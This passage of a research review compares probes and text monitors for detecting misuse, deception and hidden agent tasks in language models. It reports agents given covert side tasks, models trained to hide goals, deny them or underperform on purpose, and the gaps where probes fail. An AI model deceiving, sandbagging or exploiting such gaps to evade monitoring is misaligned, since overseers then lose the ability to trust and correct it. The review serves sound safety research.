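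The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The selected probe raises false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and misses 8.6% of short attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 ordinary requests out of a million.

On this measure, the best probes come close to the larger language models without beating them. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their new probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results table its error is 2.50%, which is lower only than Flash-Lite's. The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns, compared with 14% for Flash. The probes' main advantage is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

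The two methods work best together in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, and a cascade could have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

Kramár and colleagues state that these findings "have informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, not from the deployed system. They are still much better evidence for a monitor than a score on held-out examples resembling the training data, because every test set differed from that data in some way. But they don't explain how Gemini represents cyberattacks, since they would be the same whether the model has a single concept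 of a cyberattack or the probe assembles one from traces of many topics.

Anthropic has published the most similar work. According to Kramár and colleagues, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed in 2025 that a cascade of a probe and a language model keeps most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone. Cunningham's group also introduced the moving-average probe in the table, and their 2026 paper, "Constitutional Classifiers++", uses probes that read every layer instead of one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites a different approach from OpenAI, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning.

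### What deception probes detect

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained an influential set of deception probes in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that closely follows Zou and colleagues' method for probing honesty but uses logistic regression instead of PCA. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another on short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception.

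Like Zou and colleagues' honesty vector, a probe trained on opposite instructions may detect only that the prompt asked for a lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found evidence of this by training similar probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for honest or deliberately false answers. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. In the two models where Kumar examined these cases separately, the AUROC was at least 0.998 whether or not the model had lied. Such a probe could still warn that a model has been told to deceive, but it doesn't show that a given answer is a lie.

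Kumar's probes also failed when prompts asked for an unfamiliar writing style. Across eight styles, such as formal, poetic and sarcastic, the average AUROC fell from almost 1 to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, in the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, the averages were 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the failure was entirely due to narrow training data.

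That conclusion is too strong for the largest model, because the second experiment also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. The varied data therefore added only about 0.06, and most of the improvement came with the change of layer. The results show that a usable signal remains when the style changes, but they don't show that varied data alone would have fixed the original probe.

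Kumar also argues that deception does not lie along a single direction, but the comparison behind this claim shows only that the best direction is not the one along which activations vary most. The first principal component of the activations gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on five or more components did much better. But a logistic regression always uses a single direction, however many components it is given, and Kumar's ordinary probes scored at least 0.998.

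Testing a probe on other kinds of lie gives better evidence against a universal deception direction. In the largest Gemma model, the probe trained on instructed false answers scored 0.147 on a dataset of answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a similar failure in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, where a logistic probe averaged 0.47 across four test sets with other types of lie. Probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The comparison isn't exact, because these probes read activations from a follow-up question. Each type of lie could be decoded, but a probe trained on one type often failed on another. Sparse autoencoder features did about as well as ordinary activations, so they didn't solve the problem.

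### Role-play and the definition of a lie

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for false alarms. They wrote examples that contain false or deceptive-sounding statements but no intent to deceive:

- sarcasm, and games in which the user asks for wrong answers
- characters with limited knowledge, such as an alien or a medieval peasant
- deceptive lines that the model recites as an actor or translates

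Both probes often flagged these examples as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to surface features and framing, and cannot distinguish a false statement from an intention to deceive.

Whether all of these are errors depends on what the monitor is for. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested role-play, with characters including a medieval physician, but they count a character's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They argue that a user who reads false medical claims faces much the same risk regardless of why the model makes them. Flagging a medieval character's mistakes would therefore be a false alarm under Gupta and colleagues' definition but a correct detection under this one. No detector can satisfy both definitions, so a developer has to choose one before measuring false alarms.

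Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions both as an assistant and as one of fifteen characters, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. In their first test, the true answers follow the assistant's prompt and the false ones follow the character's, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second, true and false answers alike follow the character's prompt.

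A third test separates truth from obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, as more truthful than "[11]", which is false but in the right one. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
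| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus questions that demand a wrong answer (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes look similar in the first column, but the second shows that two of them relied heavily on the difference between prompts, while the third did not. All four earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, so they generally rated the obedient false answer as more truthful. Developers train models to be honest, so truth and compliance normally go together, and a probe can learn to detect either one.

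The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions for which the prompt calls for a wrong answer, making the true answer disobedient. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed the data to keep the probe from confusing truth with obedience. Its score with the same character prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters. Other confusions may remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two related ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

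Jayabahu isolates the problem in a game with a secret value. The model should tell the value to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Let *t* be +1 or −1 for the secret value, and let *r* be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The answer that the game requires is then

*a* = *t* × *r*

With allies, *r* is 1, so *a* equals *t*, and a probe trained only on these cases could track either one. With rivals, *a* is −*t*, so a probe that tracks the required answer ranks every case in the wrong order. The formula is the same as in Othello, where a disc's colour is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

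Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. A probe fitted only on allies scored 0.006 with rivals, averaged over three training runs, while a probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have contributed to its higher score. The secret also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The truth was still decodable, but the experiment does not show whether the model used it in choosing its answers. Reversing the first probe's output would have given 0.994, so a very low score can come from a badly chosen training set rather than missing information.

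### Falsehood probes compared with text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, addressed the problem of narrow training data with 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Their probes are meant to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. The training conversations normally contain the evidence for the truth, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used.

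Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". The reply is false if it is "Yes" after a dishonest answer or "No" after an honest one. As long as all four combinations of answer and reply occur, neither reveals the label on its own. This avoids the kind of confusion Jayabahu describes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that carried out a harmless task on a computer. In some runs, they also instructed the agent to complete a hidden task that the user had not asked for. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how much the probe's score differed between the replies "Yes" and "No". They compared the probes with prompted monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions and rated how suspicious each step was.

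| Test environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena, 628 tasks | 98.0% | 97.6% |

These differences are small, and on SHADE-Arena the probes had the higher AUROC for only two of the three largest models. The gap was wider when Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. For all three models (Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3), the best probe then caught more of the steps after the hidden task had begun than the prompted monitors did. With Qwen, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, so false-alarm rates could be higher in practice.

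The text monitors did not see the agents' system prompts or written reasoning, which they might see in deployment. The activations may reflect both, including the instruction to carry out the hidden task. This is less of a concern because steps taken before an agent started its hidden task counted as innocent, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on them. The comparison with proprietary models is less informative because their providers blocked many of the monitoring requests.

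The results on the follow-up questions also suggest that the models represent whether the reply fits what the agent did, and not just the action and the reply separately. If the activations recorded "the agent did something extra" and "the reply is No" only along two separate directions, changing the reply from "Yes" to "No" would change a linear probe's weighted sum by the same amount after every step, and the comparison would not detect the hidden task. But the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Kimi K3, and on most of the other large models they did almost as well as the more complex probes. An intervention would be needed to show that the models also use this representation.

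Hollinsworth and colleagues then examined lies that no reader could detect from the text. They used models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be true for one model and false for another. Their most flexible probe separated true from false denials with an AUROC of at least 90% for five of the eight models, and 99.7% for the best. It scored only 63% for a model trained to underperform at mathematics, perhaps because the model did not represent that goal in this context.

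For comparison, they asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and calculated how much more probability it gave to admitting a lie than to denying one. This measure had a median AUROC of 91.3%, about the same as the probe's 90.8%. The lies were therefore detectable without a trained probe, although not from the written conversation.

The *Telling FIBS* results are good evidence that probes can compete with monitors that read only actions, while using much less computation. They don't settle the dispute over sarcasm, recital and role-play, because the main tests concern agents with hidden tasks and models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. When one of their models denied its hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to paying customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest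 that the model may take on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, a probe can miss a risk that appears only when a different persona is active.

### Anthropic's workspace claim as an explanation

In Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that a language model has a limited set of representations that it can put into words and use for many different purposes. The idea comes from a theory about the human brain. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts automatic processes such as adjusting one's posture with thoughts that a person can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

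The researchers call these representations the J-space and find them in a band of intermediate layers, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.) *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The evidence goes beyond decoding, and includes these findings about Claude, Anthropic's language model:

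- Mediation: patterns in the J-space causally affect performance on reasoning tasks, although they are smaller in magnitude than other representations.
- Flexible use: once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can go on to recall its capital, its currency or its continent.
- Removal: when the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

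The removal experiment is similar to the amnesic probing that Elazar and colleagues did on BERT, and it has a built-in comparison because some abilities survived. But hard tasks are usually easier to disrupt than simple ones, so mild general damage could also harm reasoning while leaving conversation intact. Elazar and colleagues' random-direction control would test for this. Flexible use is harder to explain by damage or coincidence. The most specific test of flexible use swaps "France" for another country. If the model's answers about the capital, currency and continent all changed to match, that would be strong evidence that several processes use the same representation.

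Anthropic also reports that the J-space plays little part in correct grammar, since Claude still writes grammatically when it cannot use the J-space. If this is right, the model cannot readily put into words most of the syntax that probes like Hewitt and Manning's recover, much as people follow grammatical rules they could not state. A method that reads only verbalizable content would then miss that syntax. But the removal experiment shows only that grammar does not depend on the J-space. The J-space could still hold some grammatical information that is also stored elsewhere, as in the hydra effect.

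Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the brain theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June, and that the report was still changing, partly in response. This resembles a thorough peer review, and it may have led to better controls. But the commentators did not repeat the experiments, and their own theory supplied the framework, so this isn't independent confirmation. The Hugging Face explainer concludes that the result shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

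### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers describe the tests and safeguards of new models in system cards. Kramár and colleagues cite recent cards from Anthropic and Google as evidence that frontier developers now routinely use classifiers to screen requests and responses. Error rates on new data can be used to judge whether such a classifier works as a monitor, but claims about a model's internal states need different evidence. Gupta and colleagues consider behavioural evidence sufficient for reporting an observed failure in a model's documentation, but they treat a claim about intent as unsupported without interventions and tests of other explanations.

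Suppose a system card reported that a deception probe exceeded its threshold in 1% of test conversations. "The probe flagged 1% of conversations" would be a fair description. "The model represented its answers as deceptive in 1% of conversations" would require evidence that the probe was not detecting role-play, a style of writing or an instruction in the prompt. "The model intended to deceive" would also require evidence that changing the representation changed what the model did. Kumar's probes gave the same reading when the model had answered correctly, which shows that the first statement can be true without establishing the other two.
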